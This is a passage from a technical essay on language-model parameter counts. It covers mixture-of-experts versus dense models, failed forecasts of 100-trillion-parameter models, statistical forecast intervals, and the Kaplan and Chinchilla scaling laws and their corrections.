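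The first version of Li's paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers who reran the code, reduced this to about 1.5 trillion. Li had deducted points for wrong answers, but the code replaced negative scores with zero at each level of difficulty. This raised the scores of small models, which often guess wrongly, and made the fitted line too shallow. A score ten percentage points higher implied 4.8 times as many parameters with the zeros and 2.3 times as many without them. Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions for reasons such as a name being shared by two researchers. They regard their own figure as a sign that the method is fragile. Li's revised version drops the deduction and gives a range of about a factor of three in either direction.

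Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its models have grown since GPT-4. Between March 2023 and April 2026, their parameter counts fell by about 6 per cent a year if GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, but rose by about 70 per cent a year if it has 9.7 trillion.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Used for each token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | all | published |
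| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | published |
| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | all | published |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | all | published |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 530 billion | all | published |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | all | published |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | unknown | estimate |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 200 billion | unknown | estimate |
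| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | all | published |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 trillion | unknown | Musk |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | published |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1.5 to 9.7 trillion | unknown | estimates |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | published |
| Grok 4.8 | September 2026 | 2.5 trillion | unknown | Musk |

### Total and active parameters

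The fourth column of the table shows why a single trend line through the third would be misleading. GPT-3 is a dense network, which uses all its parameters to process every token. Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, in which layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's technical summary, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total, of which 104 billion, or less than 4 per cent, are activated.

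Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 in total, but it uses about 40 per cent fewer for each token, and so performs less computation per token than a model from six years earlier. The total count determines how much memory a model takes up, and the active count determines how much computation it needs for each token, both in training and in use. A developer can add experts to a mixture-of-experts model, and so raise the total, while leaving the computation per token almost unchanged, whereas adding parameters to a dense network increases the computation for every token.

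The right conversion between total and active parameter counts depends on what the model is for, so no single ratio works. For recalling facts, the total is the better measure of size. Li found that among mixtures of experts, total parameters account for 67 per cent of the variation in factual knowledge, and active parameters for only 41 per cent.

The growth in parameter counts since 2022 has been in the total counts of mixtures of experts. The largest dense model in the table is still PaLM, from 2022, and the latest open-weight models activate at most a fifth as many parameters as PaLM. GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture of experts too, so the tenfold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 compares two different kinds of network. That increase was the basis for the slowest exponential rate in the first section's table of forecasts.

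### Has growth really slowed to 5 per cent a year?

In spring 2026, the market-research firm Omdia reported in *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* that the parameter counts of the leading models had grown more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021, but only about 5 per cent a year since then. Five years of growth at 5 per cent a year is a total increase of 28 per cent.

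Epoch AI's database of models shows a similar levelling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which analyses a February 2026 copy of the database, finds that reported parameter counts rose steeply until 2022 and then stayed near 1 trillion for three years. But it says that actual counts have probably grown more than this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped reporting the sizes of their models.

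The measured growth rate also depends on the starting model. Megatron-Turing NLG was the largest dense model of 2021, but in January of that year Google researchers had described the Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters. When Omdia published its figure, the largest open-weight model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, also with 1.6 trillion. Growth to that point was 28 per cent a year from Megatron-Turing NLG and zero from the Switch Transformer. Kimi K3 has since raised these rates to 42 and 11 per cent respectively.

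Omdia's figure of 5 per cent a year therefore fairly summarises what developers had disclosed, but it is probably too low for what they had built. If parameter counts grew from Kimi K3's at 5 per cent a year, they would reach 100 trillion in about 2099. At 11 per cent they would reach it in 2061, and at 42 per cent in late 2036. Even 42 per cent a year is far below the 38.7-fold annual growth between GPT-1 and GPT-3.

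### Forecasts of 100 trillion parameters

Several people published extrapolations of the early growth. One, a commenter on an internet forum apparently writing in 2017, started from a network with 1 billion parameters that Google had trained in 2012 to recognise cats. By 2016 Google had a network with 130 billion. The commenter assumed that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, counted each synapse as one parameter, and concluded that a network with 100 trillion parameters would arrive around 2022 and be able to do most things people can do.

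The forecast's arithmetic is correct. Growth by a factor of 130 in four years is 3.4 times a year, and at that rate the remaining factor of 769 takes five and a half years. But the growth rate compares two different kinds of parameter count, because the 2016 network was a mixture of experts and the cat recogniser was not. PaLM, the largest dense language model in 2022, fell short of the forecast by a factor of 185.

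The best-known forecast came from Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, in Wired's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (August 2021). "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," he said, adding that it would not be ready for several years. Feldman had a commercial interest in very large models. That same week, Cerebras announced that a cluster of its machines would be able to handle models of up to 120 trillion parameters, which he called brain-scale. In VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021), he points out that models had become 1,000 times larger in two years. Extending that rate from GPT-3 gives 100 trillion parameters in the spring of 2022, so "several years" was more cautious than the trend he cited.

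The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* describes how the remark spread. The blogger who wrote it had repeated the remark in September 2021 under a headline that dropped both "about" and "several years", and that article drew 100,000 readers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the figure soon afterwards at an online meetup, but he had asked people not to publish what he said, and the blogger did not publish a correction until April 2022. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, pictures of a tiny GPT-3 beside an enormous GPT-4 reached millions of people on Twitter.

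Erdil estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had 1.8 per cent of the predicted parameters. A month after its release, Altman said the era of ever-larger models was ending and OpenAI would improve its models in other ways (Fortune, 2023). He compared the race for parameters to the earlier race for faster processor clock speeds, which chipmakers eventually abandoned.

Three of the four exponential extrapolations in the first section's table also missed. Their dates for 100 trillion parameters have passed, but the largest open-weight model has 2.8 trillion and the largest model Musk has mentioned has 10 trillion.

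### Why the early rate could not last

GPT-1 was small even for its time. A mixture-of-experts model that Google had trained more than a year earlier had over a thousand times as many parameters. OpenAI could enlarge its models very quickly because it started with an inexpensive experiment, far below the size that available hardware could hold. GPT-3 had only about a third more parameters than Google's model. Much of the 1,500-fold growth from GPT-1 to GPT-3 was a one-time increase that was possible because GPT-1 was so small.

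After that, growth had to come from larger budgets or cheaper computation. If parameters had kept growing by a factor of 38.7 a year, with the number of training tokens fixed, training compute would have grown at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computation a dollar buys has increased by 49 per cent a year since 2023, so the cost of training would still have multiplied by 26 each year. GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million to train. Three years of such growth would have raised that cost to about $1.75 trillion.

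Models became smaller even though training compute for the leading language models has kept growing about fivefold a year, so money alone does not explain the change. One reason was a 2022 change in scaling laws, which favoured training smaller models on more text. Another, according to Erdil, was the number of people using the models.

A developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it, so a larger model costs more for as long as it is in use. Until GPT-4, developers mostly tried to get the best performance from a given amount of training. When demand surged after ChatGPT, it became worthwhile to train a smaller model for longer than is optimal under the scaling laws, because the savings from running it would offset the extra training cost. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with far more compute than the Llama 2 model of the same size. Developers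 also used distillation, in which a large model produces text or other signals for training a small one.

Reasoning models strengthened this incentive. If a model writes ten tokens of private reasoning for every token it shows the user, speed and cost matter about ten times as much. Erdil estimates that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost around $3,000 per million output tokens on 2024 hardware, 300 times the price of GPT-4o, and produce only 10 to 20 tokens a second. With ten reasoning tokens for each visible one, a million visible tokens would cost about $33,000. Erdil thought this was getting close to the cost of hiring a person, and that most customers would get better results from a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that spent longer reasoning.

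Omdia instead attributes the slowdown to AI systems now getting much of their performance from software tools, which run on cheap, ordinary processors. Tool use may be helping to keep models small now, but it cannot have started the slowdown, because reported model sizes levelled off in 2022, before tool-using systems were common.

Serving costs limit the size of a model, but the limit rises as chips improve because the same money can run a larger network. This is why Erdil expected sizes to recover and why the open-weight totals have risen since 2025. If sizes follow the price of computation, though, they will grow by tens of per cent a year rather than tenfold or more.

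### How wide the interval should have been

A forecaster in 2020 could not have known all this, but could have worked out how uncertain the trend was. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a method for doing so, developed for the falling costs of technologies.

They treat the logarithm of the quantity as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm, then each year

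yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. If the shocks were all zero, this would be exact exponential growth. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes, then extends it τ years into the future. The expected squared error of the forecast, in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

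The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. A random walk does not return to its old trend line after a bad year, so shocks accumulate, and each year adds K² to the variance. This part of the error would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, or growth rate. The estimate is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. After τ years, an error in the growth rate is multiplied by τ, so its square is multiplied by τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that, the error in the growth rate matters more. The fraction in front accounts for K also being an estimate, and the formula works only if m is greater than 3.

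Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They forecast costs from past dates, using the five yearly changes before each date, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Across more than 6,000 forecasts, errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Intervals from the simple formula are therefore somewhat too narrow.

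The largest language models on Cerebras's list had 340 million parameters in 2018, 11 billion in 2019 and 175 billion in 2020. Size grew 32-fold in the first year and 16-fold in the second, or 22.7-fold a year on average. Extrapolating that rate for two more years by the same method gives 90 trillion parameters in 2022, close to the forum commenter's forecast.

The formula for the squared error doesn't work with only two yearly changes, but Farmer and Lafond also give the whole distribution of the error, which can still be used. The error divided by the estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are very heavy when there are few data. Here K is 0.50 and the square root is 2, which gives the following intervals for 2022.

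| Probability that the interval contains the outcome | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 trillion | 246 trillion |
| 80% | 4 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
| 90% | 0.16 trillion | 51,000 trillion |

PaLM's 540 billion parameters fall outside the 80 per cent interval but inside the 90 per cent one. The central forecast was 167 times too high, but by this calculation there was about a one in eight chance of an error at least that large in either direction. The 90 per cent interval is wide enough to include models smaller than GPT-3. Treating the K of 0.50 as exact would have given a 90 per cent interval of 17 trillion to 470 trillion parameters, far above PaLM's size.

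The estimate of K is probably too low as well, because it is based on only two yearly changes. Across the 53 technologies, K is about three-quarters of the annual rate of improvement, measured in logarithms, so faster trends are also more erratic. If that ratio holds for parameters, K should be about 2.4, nearly five times the estimate, and PaLM's shortfall is only about one standard deviation. Applying the ratio to parameters is itself an extrapolation, because the fastest-improving technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved by a factor of 2.3 a year, and the yearly growth factor for language models was ten times as large.

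Adding data up to 2022 did not make the forecast more useful. There were then four yearly changes to extrapolate from, with Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM as the last two models. The same method gives a central forecast of 858 trillion parameters for 2026, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.6 trillion to 1.2 million trillion. Kimi K3 falls inside this interval, but the interval is wide enough to include almost any guess.

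Measuring progress against something other than time would probably not have made the forecast accurate. Some forecasters prefer Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Wright's law with extrapolation over time and finds that their errors nearly always have the same sign and a similar size.

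### When the trend itself changes

The yearly growth factors up to 2022 fell every year, from 32 to 16, 3.0 and then 1.02, and there were good reasons for the decline. This looks like a structural break, in which the process that produces the numbers changes. The random-walk model treats the four factors as draws from one unchanging process, so it predicts a return to their geometric mean of 6.3.

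If the drift is constant, a longer record gives a better estimate of it, and the τ²/m term shrinks. But after a structural break, the older data describe a process that no longer exists, so including more of them makes the forecast worse. The formula does not show whether a break has occurred.

Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately, but some of their 53 series contain them, so the errors they measured include the effect of breaks. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting. This is much less reassuring for parameter counts than for the price of solar panels, because manufacturers always have a reason to make a product more cheaply, whereas developers add parameters only to improve a model. They stopped adding them when other ways of improving models became cheaper.

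## Why scaling laws put very large models further away

From 2020 to early 2022, developers built much larger language models but trained them on about the same amount of text. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had 175, 178 and 280 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly fewer tokens. If the number of tokens stays the same, training a network ten times as large takes only ten times as much computation.

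A larger network needs more text to make good use of its parameters, and if developers increase both network size and text, compute rises faster than size. Researchers use scaling laws to estimate how much faster. The first influential estimate was far too low, and correcting it moves the projected date for a model with 100 trillion parameters from about 2026 to about 2030.

### How compute depends on size

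Compute-optimal training splits a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens to minimize loss. If the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power a, a model with k times the parameters needs k^(1/a) times the compute. When a is less than 1, this is more than k because the number of training tokens has to grow too.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, estimated the exponent a at 0.73. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." A model ten times as large would need 23 times the compute.

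Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the exponent *a* was close to 0.5. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs together. The three exponents were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

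If a is 0.5, compute grows as the square of model size. A model ten times as large needs ten times as many tokens, and therefore 100 times the compute. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is about 20 at every scale.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the law on a large model. They calculated that Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, should have had only 40 to 70 billion for its compute budget. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. GPT-3, with two and a half times as many parameters as Chinchilla, scored 43.9. The new scaling law is now known as the Chinchilla law.

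### Where the square comes from

The formula that they fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text.

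The published values for A, B, E and the two exponents were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of each point on a chart in the DeepMind paper, then fitted the formula again. The new values describe the data much better. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up.

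| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 | 0.46 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 | 0.51 |

The best split of a compute budget follows from the formula in a few lines. Since compute C is 6ND, the number of tokens is C/(6N), and the loss becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

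As N increases, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which calculus shows to be where

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The left side measures how much the loss would fall if the parameters rose by 1 per cent, and the right side does the same for the tokens. On a fixed budget, a developer who wants 1 per cent more of one has to accept about 1 per cent less of the other, so when the two sides differ, there is something to gain by shifting the balance. Solving for N gives

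N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α + β))

where G is a constant. So a is β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is exactly one half. Compute grows as roughly the square of size because extra parameters and extra text reduce the loss at similar rates.

The two sides of the condition are far apart for Gopher. With the corrected values, its finite size adds 0.050 to the loss and its finite training text adds 0.132. An extra 1 per cent of tokens would have helped nearly three times as much as an extra 1 per cent of parameters. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.081 and 0.075, and the two sides agree to within 3 per cent. DeepMind could not have removed Gopher's 0.132 by adding parameters, because that term depends only on the 300 billion tokens of training text.

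### Compute for 100 trillion parameters

A model with 100 trillion parameters is 571 times as large as GPT-3, which took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Under the Kaplan law, training compute rises by a factor of 571^(1/0.73), or about 6,000, to 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

For a model with 10¹⁴ parameters, the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for 2 × 10¹⁵ training tokens. Training compute, estimated as six times the product of parameters and tokens, is then 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 3.8 million times GPT-3's. The model has 571 times as many parameters as GPT-3, so increasing tokens in the same proportion would multiply compute by about 327,000. The rule requires nearly twelve times as much compute as that because GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter.

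To get dates, we extrapolate the growth in training compute and convert the result into parameters. For the table, we assume that compute has grown 4.5-fold a year since GPT-3 came out in May 2020. This rate is between the 4.4-fold growth for AI models in general and the fivefold growth for the leading language models. We also assume a dense network.

| Rule for the training text | Tokens | Training compute | Date |
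|---|---|---|---|
| The same text as GPT-3 | 0.3 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | mid-2024 |
| Kaplan law, starting from GPT-3 | 3 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | early 2026 |
| Loss formula, corrected values | 1,300 trillion | 7.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP | early 2030 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 2,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | mid-2030 |
| Loss formula, published values | 26,000 trillion | 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP | early 2032 |

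Whether 2,000 trillion tokens of usable text exist is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.

The first two dates have passed, and no developer has announced such a model. The loss formula gives a good reason not to build one. By the corrected values, a 100-trillion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens would have a loss 0.062 above the floor, E. The same compute could train a 4.6-trillion-parameter model on 69 trillion tokens, for a loss only 0.037 above the floor. The real gap would probably be larger, because the giant model would have only 0.03 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, from their fit because those runs had unusually high losses.

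These laws also limit how fast parameter counts can sensibly grow. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the best model size grows 2.1-fold (the square root of 4.5), or threefold under the Kaplan law. To keep up the 38.7-fold annual growth in parameters between GPT-1 and GPT-3 with 20 tokens per parameter, developers would have had to multiply training compute by 1,500 every year.

The best size for GPT-3's compute budget was about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of the size OpenAI chose. If that size grew 2.1-fold a year, it would reach about 7 trillion by the end of 2026. This is close to the sizes of two models that Musk says xAI is training, with 6 and 10 trillion parameters, though he has not said how many of those parameters are active for each token.

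Under the squared relationship, a model with ten times as many parameters costs about a hundred times as much to train. Before GPT-4 came out, SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* estimated that training a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on the optimal amount of text would cost about $300 million, and one with 10 trillion about $30 billion. At the same prices, a model with 100 trillion parameters would have cost about $3 trillion. SemiAnalysis put the practical limit for hardware available at the time between 1 and 10 trillion parameters.

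### How small models gave the wrong exponent

The difference between exponents of 0.73 and 0.5 had a modest effect at the scale of the original experiments. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated a best size of 4.68 billion parameters from the Kaplan law and 2.86 billion from their own. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one had the lower loss. The recommended sizes differ by a factor of 1.6 at that budget, but every tenfold increase in compute multiplies this ratio by about 1.7, so it reaches about 200 at 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

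Kaplan and colleagues had fitted their law to models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They did not count the embedding table, which turns each token in the vocabulary into the list of numbers that the network works on, because the trends were cleaner without it. Leaving it out hardly changes the count for a large model. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the table for a network as wide as GPT-3 has 618 million entries, about 0.35 per cent of GPT-3's parameters. But one of the small networks they trained, with two layers and a width of 128, had about 390,000 parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it.

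As such a network grows, the parameters outside the embedding table rise from a small fraction of the total to nearly all of it, so they grow faster than the total. A law based on them therefore has too high an exponent. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) calculated the size of this effect by using the Chinchilla loss formula, in which the true exponent is about 0.5, to generate artificial training runs for 20 models of the sizes in the original study. When they left out the embeddings, the fitted exponent was 0.78 with the formula's corrected values and 0.74 with the published ones. They also trained five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

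This is very close to 0.73, but that doesn't settle the matter, because 0.73 was itself an adjusted figure. The original runs gave 0.88, and Kaplan and colleagues lowered this to 0.73 by estimating how the models would have done with a better batch size (the number of tokens the network processes between updates to its parameters). In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) set out to explain the whole difference. They reproduced the original procedure on models with 5 to 901 million parameters and then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The table gives their results for RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. A second collection gave similar exponents.

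| Procedure | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuning the settings for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so it is as large as the embedding table. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10 per cent for the largest models and about 90 per cent for the smallest.

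The next two corrections concern the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training, in a phase called the warm-up, and lower it towards the end. The original warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. This was longer than the best length for the smallest models' whole training run, so they had to process far more text than they needed just to finish the warm-up. This made small models seem to need a great deal of text for their size and large models seem to need little.

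Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the learning-rate decay, which the original runs spread over about 130 billion tokens regardless of their length. They argued that this made short runs look worse than they were. The experiments don't support this as the main cause. Matching the decay to each run's length only moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57, and Porian and colleagues eventually reached 0.50 with no decay at all. The rest of the error came from using one batch size for every model, which was so large that the best runs for small models adjusted the weights only a few hundred times.

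These errors did so much damage because they all shrink as models grow. They moved only the lower end of the line, which changed its slope, and the resulting error grew with extrapolation to larger models. An error that affected every size equally would have moved the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The data did not look suspicious. In the reproduction of the original procedure, a straight line on logarithmic axes had the wrong slope but still accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the best model size.

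In the original paper, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their equations contradicted each other at large scale, because the loss predicted for compute-optimal models eventually fell below what the amount of training text allowed. They put the contradiction at around 10¹² parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail there or earlier. A forecast for a model with 100 trillion parameters extends the laws to a hundred times that size.

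### How far the corrected law can be extended

Applying the Chinchilla law to 100 trillion parameters is also an extrapolation. The largest model used to fit it had 16 billion parameters, some 6,000 times fewer. The law held for Chinchilla, which used about 200 times as much compute as the largest of the nine fixed compute budgets, but the 100-trillion-parameter model needs two million times as much compute as Chinchilla.

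Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the exponent *a* in their formula lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, a 2026 paper on reading data from published charts, checked the same chart again and found an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times as wide as the original.

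The forecast date is still fairly precise when the uncertainty in the exponent a is estimated correctly. The standard error in the corrected fit is 0.018, so a has an 80 per cent chance of lying between 0.49 and 0.54. Extrapolation from Chinchilla gives a compute requirement for 100 trillion parameters of 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP at the lower exponent and 4.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the higher one. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the two resulting dates are ten months apart.

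That calculation covers only the scatter in the data and assumes that the law keeps its form. The Kaplan law also had small statistical errors, yet it was wrong by four years. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in their own results. When they fitted the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their data separately, the slopes differed in a way that suggests the best models for very large amounts of compute are even smaller than the law implies. If so, models with 100 trillion parameters would arrive later than 2030.

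*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that laws fitted to small models predicted results well up to about ten times the scale. It then fitted the same law to several independent sets of 128 runs, on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss, E, varied wildly. This matters for extrapolation because E makes up most of the predicted loss far beyond the data.

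A scaling law can also fail at model sizes within the range it was fitted to if the ratio of tokens to parameters is outside that range. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to models that all had the same ratio, then used them to predict models with other ratios. The Chinchilla formula had an average R² of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect prediction, and the Kaplan formula had 0.50. This matters because most models today are nowhere near 20 tokens per parameter.

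### Training beyond the optimum

The optimum in these laws is based only on training compute. Developers often save on running costs by training a smaller model on more text than the optimum, which they call overtraining.

Under the corrected loss formula, a model with half the optimal number of parameters matches the optimal model's loss if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens, which takes 26 per cent more compute. The developer recovers the extra compute once users have put about 1.6 times as many tokens through the model as the larger one would have needed for training. A model a quarter of the optimal size needs 18 times the tokens and 4.5 times the compute. Below about a seventh of the optimal size, no amount of training text is enough to match the larger model, because the loss from the network's finite size already exceeds that model's entire avoidable loss.

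Small models are now trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the training budgets of several open models, including 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, or 9,000 per parameter, and 15 trillion for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

Sources disagree about how close to the optimum the largest models are trained. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that developers still frequently train the largest model in a family close to it. Their main example is Meta's Llama 3 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 39 tokens per parameter. Meta estimated the optimum by fitting a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, and they show that this method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 per cent. The mistake wasted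 only 6.5 per cent of the compute, because the loss changes slowly near the optimum.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, state instead that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. They attribute this to the cost of running the models, both for users and during reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. They do not name the models or show how they arrived at the figure. Both accounts could be true, since Llama 3 dates from 2024 and reinforcement learning has expanded greatly since.

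If "100 times overtrained" means 2,000 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 1.2 × 10³² FLOP, and its date would move from mid-2030 to mid-2033. Overtraining is therefore another reason not to expect very large models soon, though it is also a reason to doubt that the optimum predicts what developers will build.

Small networks have a further advantage in systems that try a problem many times. Suppose a large model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time and one a tenth of its size solves it 10 per cent of the time. The small model can make ten attempts with the compute the large one uses for a single attempt, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included repeated attempts in a scaling law. They fitted it to 106 models and eight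 sets of simple tasks, with one fixed compute budget for training the model and another for running it. The best models were far smaller than the Chinchilla law recommends and trained on far more text. The researchers then tested this by training heavily overtrained models, which outperformed the Chinchilla-optimal ones.

The result depends on recognising the correct answer among the attempts, which is easy for a program with tests and hard for an essay. All the models also had fewer than a billion parameters, while the forecasts run up to 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the Kaplan law later had to be revised, the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

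### Total parameters can still grow

A mixture of experts can reach a large parameter count with less training compute than a dense network, because the compute depends on the parameters active for each token. Trinity Large, another model listed in *UberWeb*, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense network of the same total size would have needed 31 times as much compute to train on the same text.

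*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) extends the Chinchilla formula to such networks by adding terms for sparsity, the share of the network that is not used for each token. At all five compute budgets tested, greater sparsity raised the best total number of parameters, lowered the best number of active parameters, and reduced the loss. So as developers make their models sparser, total parameter counts can grow faster than 2.1-fold a year.

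Using only some of a model's parameters for each token could bring 100 trillion parameters much closer. Kimi K3 activates 3.7 per cent of its parameters, and at that ratio a model with 100 trillion would use 3.7 trillion for each token. With 20 training tokens per active parameter, training it would take 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly less than under the Kaplan law, and the date is again early 2026. With 20 tokens per total parameter, it would take 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the date is 2028. Nobody has tested which ratio is right for models near this size. A forecaster who set the target by counting synapses would also have to decide whether a parameter that is idle for most tokens counts as much as one that is always used.

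A developer who wants a capable model has no reason to aim for 100 trillion parameters. Under the corrected formula, a compute-optimal dense model of that size would have a loss of 1.830, while one with 10 trillion parameters would reach 1.846 using about a ninetieth of the compute. The difference of 0.016 is about half the standard error in E, the minimum loss that both models are approaching.

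## How long training compute can keep growing

The dates in the previous section depend on training compute continuing to grow 4.5-fold a year. Premise 2 of the argument is a similar assumption, that growth will continue for long enough. Since 2018, when OpenAI drew attention to how fast training compute was rising, forecasters have disagreed about how long the growth will last.

### OpenAI's trend and two ways to read it

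OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates the training compute behind well-known results, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that revived interest in neural networks, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in October 2017. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation, usually 33 per cent. AlexNet trained on two graphics processors for five to six days, and the two methods give 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for that run. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) AlphaGo Zero's training used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet's.

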